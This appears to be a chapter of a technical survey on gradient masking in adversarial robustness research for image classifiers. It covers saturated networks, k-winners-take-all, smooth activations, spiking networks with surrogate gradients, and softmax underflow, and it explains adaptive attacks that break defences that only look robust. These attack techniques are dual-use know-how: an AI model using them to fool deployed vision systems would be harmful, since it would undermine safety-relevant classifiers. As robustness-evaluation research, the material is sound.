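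This shrinkage doesn't harm FGSM or PGD until the computer rounds the gradient to zero, but that can happen while the true gradient is still far larger than the smallest number the computer can store. At an input of 18, the sigmoid's output is 0.999999985, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as exactly 1. Software that computes the slope from the stored output gets 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, although the true slope is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. If every path between a pixel and the loss contains such a unit, the pixel's gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the pixel unchanged.

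### Saturating networks

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) deliberately saturated their networks in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They took the idea from the branches of nerve cells, which often behave like switches, and hoped that small changes to the input would die out before reaching the network's output. During training they added a penalty for every unit outside the flat part of its activation function. For a sigmoid the penalty was the function's slope, and for a ReLU it was the unit's output, which pushes the unit towards zero.

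They tested the networks on MNIST with FGSM and a budget of 0.25. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Network | Ordinary training | Training on FGSM examples | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, sigmoid | 0% | 81.71% | 94.43% |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 0.41% | 91.04% | 94.59% |
| Convolutional, ReLU | 5.62% | 83.83% | 98.45% |

Longer attacks often failed too. In one case, 30 million iterations of gradient descent could not make a saturated network classify a 3 as a 7. Nayebi and Ganguli took such failures as evidence of robustness, but the attack's formula does not limit the perturbation, so by the unlimited-budget test they were a warning sign of gradient masking. The two researchers also found that the output hardly changed over long stretches between two images and then changed very steeply where the predicted class switched, which is the same shape as Goodfellow's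 staircase.

Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, traced the failed attacks to numerical precision. They trained three-layer networks with the same penalty. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of images, every entry was zero, so FGSM returned the original image. On the remaining images, it succeeded 62% of the time.

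They fixed this by lowering the gain of the sigmoids, replacing σ(x) with σ(gx) for some g below 1, while computing the adversarial example. For a unit with an input of 40, the computer originally stores an output of 1 and computes a slope of 0. With a gain of 0.1, the output is 0.98, still close to 1, and the slope is about 0.002, which the computer can represent. The attacker runs FGSM on this lower-gain copy and gives the result to the original network.

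| Saturated network | No attack | FGSM | FGSM with the repaired gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

In the ReLU network, the saturation was in the softmax (covered in a later section), and scaling down the last layer's outputs was enough to fix it.

Brendel and Bethge didn't have the original code, so they could not be certain that the same attack would break the original networks. They also did not test a convolutional network, the type with the highest claimed accuracy. But a network trained with the same penalty appeared just as robust until a one-step attack broke it, so there is little reason to believe the original figures.

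### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, went further and proposed an activation function whose purpose is to make the gradient useless. The k-winners-take-all function, or k-WTA, looks at all the values in a layer together:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest values in y, and 0 otherwise

The designer sets k as a fixed share of the layer, 10% in the version with the strongest reported results.

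Suppose a layer with the values (0.90, 0.51, 0.50, 0.10) keeps only its k = 2 largest values and feeds a unit with weights (1, 2, −2, 1). The unit computes 0.90 + 1.02 = 1.92. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value from 0.50 to 0.52, it replaces the second, and the unit computes 0.90 − 1.04 = −0.14. With ReLU, the same change would have moved the output only from 1.02 to 0.98. The gradient at the original image doesn't reflect the jump, because the third value had no effect on the output until it entered the top two.

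A ReLU network's output is continuous, and only its slope jumps. *RCR-AF* (2025), which proposes another activation function, nevertheless describes attacks as exploiting "discontinuous decision boundaries" that ReLU creates.

Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even a small change to the input almost always changes the set of winners. The network can still learn, because different training images mostly have different winners. One weight update therefore changes the winners for few images, and the average loss over the training set stays fairly smooth.

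k-WTA's developers argued that it would withstand BPDA because an attacker would need a smooth approximation at every layer, and the errors would accumulate. They also noted that white-box attacks succeeded more often than transferred examples, as they normally do. Tramèr and colleagues replied that this comparison was too weak. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) likewise calls the original transfer test weak and not adaptive. Nobody had yet tried an attack that queries the k-WTA network itself.

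When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 20 to 40, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. A plot showed that when the input moved by just 0.1% in a random direction, the network's output jumped several times and stayed roughly level between jumps. A gradient computed on one level therefore gave the attack no information about the next.

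Their attack averaged over many levels at once. At each of 100 steps, it drew 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the perturbation budget, and estimated one average gradient from them. The attack worked, but it took a lot of compute because it needed two million perturbed inputs per image.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | ReLU, original tests | k-WTA, original tests | k-WTA, adaptive attack |
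|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 43.6% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Tramèr and colleagues quote the 50.7% as 50.0%. Their printed formula averages the network's gradients at the perturbed points, although they had intended to use finite differences. An attacker facing another discontinuous network should prefer finite differences, because exact gradients leave out the jumps and would average to zero on a pure staircase function.

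### The attack inside training

In the second row of that table, k-WTA left the network with almost no accuracy, whereas the same training with ReLU kept 43.6% under the original tests. As with thermometer encoding, k-WTA weakened the attack used in training as well as the evaluator's, so it raised measured robustness while lowering real robustness.

A smooth activation function should give attacks better gradients. The attack used in training then finds harder examples, so the network learns more, and the attack used in evaluation works better, so it is less likely to overestimate robustness. A gain in robust accuracy is therefore more credible when it comes with better gradients than with worse ones.

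In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argued that ReLU's sudden change of slope at zero harms both parts of adversarial training, computing the examples and updating the weights. To separate the two effects on ImageNet, they kept ReLU in the forward pass and used the slope of a smooth function in the backward pass of one part or the other, as in BPDA. The function was a sharpened softplus, (1/10) · log(1 + e¹⁰ˣ), which follows ReLU closely but changes slope gradually. They trained a ResNet-50 against one-step PGD and tested it against 200-step PGD, both with a budget of 4/255.

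| Change to the network | No attack | PGD, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None (ReLU throughout) | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Smooth slope when computing training examples | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Smooth slope when updating weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Smooth slope in both | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| Sharpened softplus in forward and backward passes | about the same | 38.7% |
| SiLU in forward and backward passes | 69.7% | 42.3% |

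Smooth activation functions help partly by strengthening the training attack, but this accounts for only 1.5 of the 9.3 points between the first row and the last. Better weight updates contribute more. Over a third of the total comes from choosing SiLU over softplus, which smoothness doesn't explain, since both functions are smooth.

Replacing ReLU's slope with a smooth one when computing gradients strengthens the attack. It lowered accuracy under one-step PGD from 16.9% to 12.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and from 48.7% to 48.0% for an adversarially trained one. ReLU therefore masks gradients very slightly, at least from a one-step attack. Training with two PGD steps instead of one raised robustness by 0.6 points with ReLU unchanged. Training for twice as long raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

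### Is smoothness the cause?

Softplus, SiLU and GELU also differ from ReLU in that they return nonzero values for negative inputs. Xie and colleagues therefore designed a smooth function that, like ReLU, is zero for all negative inputs, and it still reached 40.3%.

ELU returns x for positive inputs and α(eˣ − 1) for negative ones, so its slope is continuous only when α is 1. At other values, the function has a corner at zero. As α rose from 1 to 2, robust accuracy fell from 41.1% to 33.2%. CELU, a variant that stays smooth for every α, lost only half a point. ELU with α = 2 is also twice as steep as CELU just below zero, which could explain some of the gap, but the comparison is still good evidence that the corner itself lowers robustness.

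The SiLU network's accuracy fell from 48.7% under 5 steps of PGD to 43.7% under 10, 42.7% under 50 and 42.3% under 200, and a perturbation budget of 16/255 reduced it to zero. These results rule out too few attack steps as the explanation for its robustness. But the ImageNet tests for masking included no gradient-free attack and no loss based on logits, so some of the gain could disappear under AutoAttack.

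EfficientNet-L1, a much larger network, reached 82.2% clean and 58.6% robust accuracy with SiLU, up from the previous best of 72.7% and 47.0%. The previous best network already used softplus, so much of this improvement comes from the larger and better architecture. Comparing ResNets gives a fairer measure of the activation function's contribution. A ResNet-50 with SiLU had higher robust accuracy (42.3%) than a ResNet-152 with ReLU (39.4%), even though the ResNet-152 is three times as deep.

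### Later results on CIFAR-10

The advantage only partly carried over to smaller images. Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack. GELU beat ReLU by 0.7 points and softplus beat it by 2.3, but SiLU, the best function on ImageNet, did worse than ReLU, and so did ELU. The networks using SiLU and ELU also had higher error on the training images, so they were already failing to fit the data.

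Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, offer an explanation based on how sharply the activation function bends, which they measure by the largest value of its second derivative. SiLU belongs to the family x · σ(αx), for which this value is α/2. Ordinary SiLU has α = 1, so its value is 0.5, while ReLU's is infinite because of its corner. The table shows results for ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with one method of adversarial training.

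| Function | Sharpest bend | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| x · σ(14x) | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

Across two architectures, three training methods and both CIFAR datasets, robust accuracy peaked when the activation function's bend was between 4 and 10. With a gentler bend, the network is too close to linear to fit the data well. This explains why SiLU, with a bend of 0.5, failed on CIFAR-10, but not why it succeeded on ImageNet with the same bend.

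Yu and colleagues trained each setting once and compared a tuned function with rivals at their default settings, so the 3.4-point lead over ReLU may be somewhat inflated. GELU's lead of 0.3 points is too small to be meaningful. Yu and colleagues attribute the optimum to a flatter loss surface with respect to the weights, which fits the ImageNet result that better weight updates matter more than a better attack. However, they measured flatness on ordinarily trained networks, so the link to adversarial training is indirect.

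Other comparisons point in different directions:

- *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) credits low curvature instead of smoothness. Functions that bend gently reduced robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images declines late in training, and the benefit extended to functions with corners.
- *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) cites a study of training settings that confirmed an advantage for smooth functions over ReLU.
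- *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) compared eleven functions in adversarial training. Some of them beat ReLU on clean images but did worse under attack, while CELU beat it on both counts when PGD with many iterations generated the adversarial examples.

Replacing ReLU with a suitable smooth function probably adds a few points of real robustness, but which function is suitable depends on the dataset and the training method.

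### Activation amplification and attenuation

A recent proposal rescales activations instead of replacing the activation function. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, insert a small module called A3 near the end of a network. For each image it works as follows:

1. Average each channel over the image, and combine the averages through a learned matrix into one score per channel.
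2. Turn each score into a mask value m = σ((score + random noise)/0.1), which is usually very close to 0 or 1.
3. Add up the absolute activations of all channels (s₁) and of the masked channels, where m is near 1 (s₂), and compute f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁).
4. Multiply the masked channels by 1 − f and the others by f.

If the total is 1,000 and the masked channels make up 500 of it, f is 0.90. In the attenuated version, the masked channels keep 10% of their size and the others keep 90%. During training the module also computes an amplified version by multiplying the masked channels by 1.9 and the others by 1.1. Two extra loss terms use the amplified version as a negative example. One penalises the network if the attenuated version has a higher loss on an adversarial image than the amplified version has. The other pulls the attenuated logits for clean and adversarial images together, and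 away from the amplified ones. At test time only the attenuated version runs.

Related methods also select the largest activations, as k-WTA does. Gonçalves and colleagues cite the defeat of k-WTA as their reason for using a differentiable mask instead. This removes one cause of gradient masking, but a differentiable component can still mask gradients, as Boytsov and colleagues' front end did.

These results are for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The middle row shows the network trained with A3 but tested with the module switched off.

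| Network | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini and Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without A3 | 47.51% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module off | 48.87% | 51.62% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 57.01% | 52.33% | 47.28% |

The gain shrinks from 9.5 points under PGD to 3.0 under AutoAttack. Switching the module on adds 8.1 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack, so nearly all of its direct effect is to weaken PGD. Most of the improvement that remains under AutoAttack is present with the module off, so it comes from the training. The module also does little to weaken Carlini and Wagner's attack, which follows gradients as PGD does. This suggests that the module weakens PGD mainly because PGD uses cross-entropy loss.

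Two other experiments in the same paper are consistent with this. Moving the module from after the last block of the ResNet to after the first gave 49.48% accuracy under PGD and 47.02% under AutoAttack. Replacing the smooth mask with a hard threshold gave 50.10% and 46.83%. Both variants are within half a point of the main version under AutoAttack, but only the main version, whose differentiable mask was chosen to avoid obfuscation, has a suspiciously large advantage under PGD.

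Gonçalves and colleagues present three checks for obfuscated gradients. Accuracy falls as PGD takes more steps and as the perturbation budget grows, and Square Attack is weaker than AutoAttack's three gradient attacks. A3 passes all three checks, but so did networks that other researchers later found to have misleading gradients. The first two checks vary only PGD's number of steps and budget, so they can't detect a problem with its loss function.

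The checks follow guidelines from Athalye and colleagues, who also said that any proposed defence must include an attempted adaptive attack. The three checks are not enough because none of them is such an attack. An obvious adaptive attack would compute gradients with the module switched off, use a loss based on logits, and test the resulting images on the full network. If the mask's noise stays on at test time, the attack should also average over several draws. Until somebody tries this, the three-point gain under AutoAttack is plausible but provisional, and the larger gain under PGD should not count as robustness.

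## What happens when the activation is a step function?

A step function jumps from one value to another at a threshold and is flat everywhere else. Like Goodfellow's staircase, it has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, where the slope is undefined. A whole layer of such units makes the input gradient zero for practically every image, so FGSM and PGD can't use it to tell how to change the image. It would also stop the earlier layers from learning, because their weight gradients are multiplied by the same zero slopes.

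Designers therefore train these networks with a surrogate gradient. They keep the step function on the forward pass and use the slope of a smoother function on the backward pass. An attacker can use the same method, which is similar to BPDA. But the attacker has to choose the smoother function, and a poor choice can make a vulnerable network look robust.

### Binarised and quantised networks

A binarised network limits its activations, and usually its weights, to −1 and +1. A quantised network rounds them to a larger set of levels, such as 256 for 8-bit numbers. The usual surrogate for both is the straight-through estimator, which treats the slope as 1. In binarised networks it often uses this slope only for inputs between −1 and 1, so a unit with an input of 3 passes back no gradient. An attacker can restore the gradient by widening that range on the backward pass, much as Brendel and Bethge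 lowered the gain of saturated sigmoids.

Binarised networks can also produce very large logits, since each logit may be the sum of hundreds of +1 and −1 terms. Large logits can shrink the gradient through the softmax to zero. Dividing the logits by a constant prevents this without changing the predicted class, as the next section explains.

Milder rounding seems to do little to prevent attacks. *Fluently Lying* reports that PGD still made an ordinary object detector lose its detections after quantisation to 8 or 4 bits.

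### Spikes over time

Spiking neural networks use step functions throughout. Their units imitate nerve cells by sending brief pulses, or spikes, and special chips can run them on very little energy. The usual model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps a running total called the membrane potential, u, which it updates at each time step:

u[t] = τ · u[t−1] · (1 − s[t−1]) + input[t]

The neuron fires (s[t] = 1) if the potential u[t] reaches a threshold, and otherwise s[t] = 0. The factor τ makes the previous potential decay, and the factor 1 − s[t−1] resets it to zero after a spike.

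Suppose τ is 0.5, the threshold is 1 and the input is 0.60 at each of four steps. The potential is 0.60, then 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90, then 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05. The neuron fires at the third step and resets, so the fourth potential is 0.60. Raising the input to 0.61 does not change the spikes, so the true derivative is zero. Raising it to 0.67 makes the neuron fire at the second and fourth steps, which doubles its output.

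The software computes gradients with backpropagation through time, which treats the four time steps as four linked copies of the network with the same weights and applies the chain rule across all of them. A path from the loss to the input can go down through the layers within one time step or back along a neuron's potential to an earlier step. Every path crosses at least one firing decision in each layer, and at each firing decision the software replaces the true slope of zero with the surrogate's slope.

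### The width of the surrogate

One simple surrogate is a rectangle of half-width w. Its slope is 1/(2w) if the potential is within w of the threshold, and zero otherwise. For the neuron above with an input of 0.60, the slopes are:

| Width w | Steps 1 and 4 (0.40 below threshold) | Step 2 (0.10 below) | Step 3 (0.05 above) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
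| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A narrow surrogate makes the gradient vanish. At the narrowest width, the neuron passes back no gradient, although a modest rise in its input would double the number of spikes it fires. A wide surrogate makes the gradient inaccurate. At the widest setting, a neuron with a potential of −0.8 would pass back as much gradient as one about to fire, even though its potential must rise by 1.8 before it fires.

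*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a finished spiking network runs without its surrogate, so a device may not store it for an attacker to find. Even if the attacker has the surrogate, it may not give a good input gradient, because the designer chose it to train the weights well.

The paper proposes a surrogate that adapts to the network. The idea resembles finite differences. It nudges a neuron's potential up and down by random amounts typical of that part of the network, and averages the resulting change in the step function's output. If the potentials have standard deviation σ, the average works out as a bell curve:

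slope = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(u − threshold)² / 2σ²)

The surrogate is wider when the potentials are more spread out. The final version also moves the surrogate's peak to 0.5σ above the threshold, because most neurons are below the threshold most of the time and would otherwise dominate the gradient.

The table shows FGSM's success rate against spiking ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. "Arctan" and "triangle" are two other fixed shapes.

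| Surrogate used in training | Attack reuses it | Attack uses rectangle, w = 0.5 | Attack uses the best fixed surrogate | Attack uses the adaptive surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, w = 0.5 | 29.25% | 29.25% | 65.35% | 79.85% |
| Rectangle, w = 1 | 52.36% | 27.20% | 68.56% | 79.56% |
| Rectangle, w = 2 | 73.03% | 20.99% | 73.03% | 84.68% |
| Arctan | 66.91% | 25.72% | 66.91% | 82.07% |
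| Triangle | 36.31% | 26.34% | 68.09% | 79.77% |

The network in the second row looks fairly robust or very vulnerable depending only on which surrogate the attacker uses. The designer's choice has much less effect, because the adaptive attack succeeds on 80% to 85% of images in every row.

More attack steps make up for a poor surrogate if the network is undefended. With PGD at the same budget, attacks that reused the training surrogate succeeded on 99.81% of images, and those that used the adaptive surrogate succeeded on all of them. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, reusing the training surrogate succeeded on only 28.23% of images, compared with 62.16% for the adaptive surrogate. This second result is more worrying because defended networks are the ones whose robustness people want to measure.

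The adaptive surrogate isn't always the strongest. On CIFAR-100 with a budget of 2/255, PGD succeeded on 78.50% of images with it and on 86.95% with HART, an earlier attack that combines the rate and timing of spikes. Some attacks also fail almost completely on particular networks. RGA, which computes gradients from average firing rates, succeeded on only 2.84% of ImageNet images against a spiking transformer, while the other three PGD attacks succeeded almost every time. Testing with RGA alone would have made the network look extremely robust.

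Some spiking networks also take step-like inputs. Event cameras record changes in brightness, and many chips accept these recordings only as pixels of 0 or 1. Flipping such a pixel is a large change, so even a good gradient only roughly predicts the effect on the loss. For these inputs, the same paper uses the gradient to shortlist pixels, then flips each one and measures the actual change in loss. By changing at most 800 pixels, or 0.24% of the input, the full attack fooled a CIFAR-10 network of this kind on 82% of recordings.

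### Trying many surrogates

Since no surrogate is reliably best, an evaluator can try many and take the worst case for each image, as AutoAttack does. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues, 2025) used 19 backward passes this way. They included triangles, rectangles and exponential curves of several widths, the straight-through estimator, a gradient based on firing rates, and a backward pass that replaces the spiking neurons with ReLUs.

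They tested VGG-16 networks with 90% of the weights removed. They adversarially trained one from scratch as a spiking network. They made another by adversarially training an ordinary network, swapping its ReLUs for spiking neurons and adversarially training it further. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM at 8/255.

| Gradient used by FGSM | Trained from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|
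| No attack | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Straight-through estimator | 85.78% | 88.83% |
| Triangle, width 0.25 | 81.28% | 84.04% |
| Triangle, width 1 (as in training) | 38.79% | 54.81% |
| Best single surrogate | 34.29% | 50.40% |
| All 19 | 27.8% | 41.1% |

Reusing the training surrogate, which Schmolli and colleagues call common in this field, overstated accuracy by 11 to 14 points. Part of that difference comes from making 19 attempts instead of one, since different one-step attacks succeed on different images. But the best single surrogate also beat the training surrogate by more than four points on both networks.

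When attacks on the converted network used the full set of surrogates, its accuracy was 26.1% under ten-step PGD and 21.1% under APGD-CE. Under Square Attack, which needs no surrogate, accuracy was 36.3% after 5,000 queries. The white-box attacks were stronger, as expected when gradients aren't masked, so there is no strong sign of remaining masking. Ten steps may still be slightly too few, since accuracy on a network with 30% of its weights removed fell from 27.9% after 10 steps to 25.4% after 40.

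In these tests, spiking neurons had no clear advantage over ReLUs. Under APGD-CE, the converted spiking network was more accurate than the ordinary network at a budget of 8/255 (21.1% vs. 19.3%) but less accurate at 4/255 (47.9% vs. 57.9%). Under Square Attack, the ordinary network did better after 500 queries, and the spiking network did better only after 5,000.

### Random feedback

A network's training rule can also spoil the gradient. Backpropagation sends errors back through the same weights used in the forward pass, which seems implausible in a brain and is awkward to implement on some chips. Local learning rules avoid this. Feedback alignment replaces the backward weights with fixed random numbers, direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to each layer through random matrices, and a third rule gives each layer its own error to minimise.

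In that case, an attacker who uses the training software to compute an input gradient gets one calculated with random numbers in place of weights. Suppose a unit weights a pixel by 2 and the loss rises with the unit's output, so raising the pixel raises the loss. If the random number replacing the weight is −0.5, the computed gradient has the wrong sign and FGSM lowers the pixel.

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, Lin and Sengupta (2025) replaced the backward weights of small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random matrices. FGSM did less and less damage as they replaced more layers. They then copied the trained weights into an identical network that used ordinary backpropagation with surrogate gradients, and used that network to compute the attack. This hybrid attack was stronger than attacks computed through the local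 learning rules on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of hand gestures from an event camera. It also worked on networks without spikes.

The hybrid is an ordinary white-box attack with a better backward pass, because the copy computes exactly the same function as the original. Lin and Sengupta call it a transfer attack, which seems unnecessary. They also describe the masking as a new type, outside Athalye and colleagues' three, but this seems unnecessary too, because incorrect gradients already count as shattered. The attacker's software causes the incorrect gradients, and anyone with the weights can avoid the problem.

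The hybrid attack damaged ordinary networks more than spiking ones, which the paper attributes to the way spikes discretise the signal. This explanation remains uncertain because the paper used only FGSM and three-step PGD, and included no gradient-free attack to check whether the spiking networks' surrogate gradients were good enough.

### Moving potentials away from the threshold

*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that acts on the distance between each neuron's potential u and its threshold, which surrogate gradients depend on. It adds a training penalty of max(0, δ − |u − threshold|) for each neuron, which pushes u at least δ away from the threshold, and it adds random noise to the potentials. The penalty closely resembles the one that Nayebi and Ganguli used to saturate their networks.

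This could lower an attack's success in two ways. A neuron far from its threshold needs a larger disturbance to change its output, which would be real robustness. Most surrogates also give it a smaller slope, or none, which would be masking. Wang and colleagues treat the smaller gradient as a benefit in itself, arguing that it lowers an upper bound on the damage an attack can do. But that bound applies to the network's true derivative, so shrinking a surrogate gradient guarantees nothing about the network's output.

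The table gives their results for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Defence | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 93.32% | 14.05% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 88.79% | 51.40% | 11.67% | 0.45% |
| Adversarial | No | 91.32% | 39.14% | 21.15% | 12.93% |
| Adversarial | Yes | 88.16% | 63.03% | 42.52% | 20.11% |

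With ordinary training, the defence raises accuracy by 37 points under FGSM but by less than half a point under 40 steps of PGD, so it mostly delays the attack. With adversarial training, the gain after 40 steps is seven points, but accuracy was still falling at that point.

Tests on CIFAR-100 support the same conclusion. They used a stronger attack that targets several wrong classes and averages three gradients to allow for the noise. The defence led a rival method by 4.4 points after 7 steps (21.23% against 16.88%) but by only 0.1 after 40 steps (7.40% against 7.33%). Both still beat plain adversarial training, at 3.92%. None of these comparisons varies the surrogate, although a wider one would be an obvious choice for attacking a defence that moves potentials away from the threshold.

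### Are sparse gradients a form of robustness?

Luu and Luu (2026), in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, claim that some spiking networks resist attacks without any defence. They compared two residual designs. SEW-ResNet adds the skip connection after the neurons have fired, while Spiking-ResNet passes the sum through another spiking neuron. On CIFAR-10, an undefended SEW-ResNet50 had 73.34% accuracy on clean images and 40.55% under seven-step PGD at 8/255. The best adversarially trained spiking network in their comparison had 92.69% on clean images and 22.71% under attack.

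They attribute the resilience to sparse gradients. Inside SEW-ResNet18's residual blocks, 29% of the gradient entries were zero at the spiking neurons and 38% at the max-pooling layers, which pass back a gradient only to the largest value in each small region. When they replaced max pooling with average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly, SEW-ResNet50's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.55% to 33.29% and its clean accuracy rose by about two points. The size of the gradients stayed stable, so they argue that masking isn't the cause.

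The pooling experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because if sparse gradients merely make PGD weaker, making them denser should also lower accuracy under PGD. Stable gradient sizes rule out vanishing and exploding gradients, but a surrogate gradient of reasonable size can still point in the wrong direction.

The main weakness is the choice of surrogate. The paper names only the arctan curve used in training, and it reports no transfer or gradient-free attacks. In the FGSM tests on ResNet-18 described above, reusing arctan against an arctan-trained network succeeded on 66.91% of images, compared with 82.07% for the adaptive surrogate. That was a different network, but a similar shortfall here would remove much of the claimed advantage.

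The input encoding may be a further obstacle. The networks use phase coding, which represents each pixel value by spikes with weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, much like binary digits. Raising an 8-bit brightness level from 127 to 128 changes all eight digits. Like thermometer encoding, this conversion is a step function, and the paper doesn't explain how the attack computes a gradient through it.

The contrast between the two designs is also less sharp than claimed. On CIFAR-100, Spiking-ResNet18's accuracy fell from 23.23% on clean images to 11.15% under PGD, so it kept about half. SEW-ResNet18's accuracy fell from 42.19% to 13.47%, so it kept about a third. Only the deeper Spiking-ResNets lost nearly all their accuracy, and theirs was already low on clean images.

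Luu and Luu write that obfuscated gradients may have influenced their benchmark results, and they call for stronger attacks on networks with very sparse gradients. One such attack would use max pooling on the forward pass and average pooling's gradient on the backward pass, and would try a range of surrogates. Until someone runs such a test, masking explains the results at least as well as robustness does.

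### A spiking object detector

The dispute over the detector in *Fluently Lying* is different because the attack clearly works. Ten-step PGD at 8/255 cut the accuracy of EMS-YOLO, a spiking detector, from 0.528 to 0.042 (1 is perfect). But the detector still reported 71% as many objects as before, nearly all of them wrong, whereas an ordinary detector reported almost none. The paper presents this as a new kind of failure, but masking might explain it, because a poorly guided attack could produce the same pattern.

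A 100-step APGD attack left slightly higher accuracy (0.056) than ten-step PGD, which the paper acknowledges looks like a sign of obfuscated gradients. However, the attack minimises the detector's total confidence, so it targets detections and lowers accuracy only as a side effect. This could explain the result without obfuscated gradients, since the longer attack removed 89% of detections, compared with 29% for ten-step PGD.

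By the same measure, ten-step PGD became less effective as its budget grew, which the accuracy figures do not show. It removed 75.4% of detections with a budget of 2/255, 72.2% with 4/255 and only 29.0% with 8/255. A larger budget should never make an attack worse at its goal. The step size grew with the budget, so the larger steps may have overshot, which suggests that the surrogate gradient was reliable only over short distances.

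The paper gives three arguments against gradient masking. The first is that transferred examples failed, which is weak evidence without a substitute model similar to the target. The second is that more attack steps removed more detections, which shows that the gradient has some value but also that ten steps were too few. The third is based on a modified attack that also tries to disturb the membrane potentials. It increased the loss of accuracy on EMS-YOLO from 92.0% to 94.4% and had almost no effect on three other spiking detectors. This also suggests that the gradient contains some information, but the gain is small. The paper doesn't report query-only attacks or full AutoAttack, which would show whether the false detections survive a better-guided attack.

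## How does softmax produce zero gradients?

Unlike a step function, softmax is smooth and never has a slope of exactly zero, but a computer may round the slope to zero when the network is very sure of the right answer. PGD on the cross-entropy loss then has no direction to follow, even if a small change to the image would fool the network. Vision transformers also use softmax inside their layers, where it can weaken the gradient without removing it.

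### The gradient at the logits

The cross-entropy loss for an image of class y is

L = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is the probability pᵢ. The first term adds −1 if i is the true class and nothing otherwise. Together,

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − 1[i = y]

The gradient is therefore the list of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for all the others. The chain rule carries it back to the image:

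∇ₓL = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. An attack that follows this gradient lowers the true class's logit and raises the others, with most weight on the likeliest wrong class. As p_y approaches 1, every coefficient approaches 0. That alone wouldn't stop FGSM or PGD, which use only the signs of the gradient, but the computer also has to store these tiny coefficients.

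### Gaps of 5, 20 and 110

Take two classes, and call the true class's logit minus the other logit the gap. The wrong class has probability 1/(1 + e^gap), which is about e^(−gap) when the gap is large. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two components of the gradient come out as follows:

| Gap | Exact probability of the wrong class | Stored probability of the true class | True-class component | Wrong-class component |
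|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7 × 10⁻³ | 0.9933 | −6.7 × 10⁻³ | 6.7 × 10⁻³ |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits and a separate exponent. The exponent lets it store 0.0000000021 accurately, but the numbers it can store just below 1 are 0.00000006 apart, so 0.9999999979 rounds to exactly 1. The true-class component therefore disappears first, at a gap of about 17. The wrong-class component underflows to zero at a gap of about 104, when it falls below the smallest positive number the format can store, 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Some systems save time by rounding everything below 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ to zero, which lowers the gap at which underflow occurs to about 87.

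At a gap of 110, the gradient is zero for every pixel and PGD stays where it started. At a gap of 20, PGD moves, but it may move in the wrong direction. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the true class's logit five times as fast as the other logit. The exact gradient is negative, so the attacker should darken the pixel, but the computed gradient is missing the true class's term and is positive, so the attacker brightens it.

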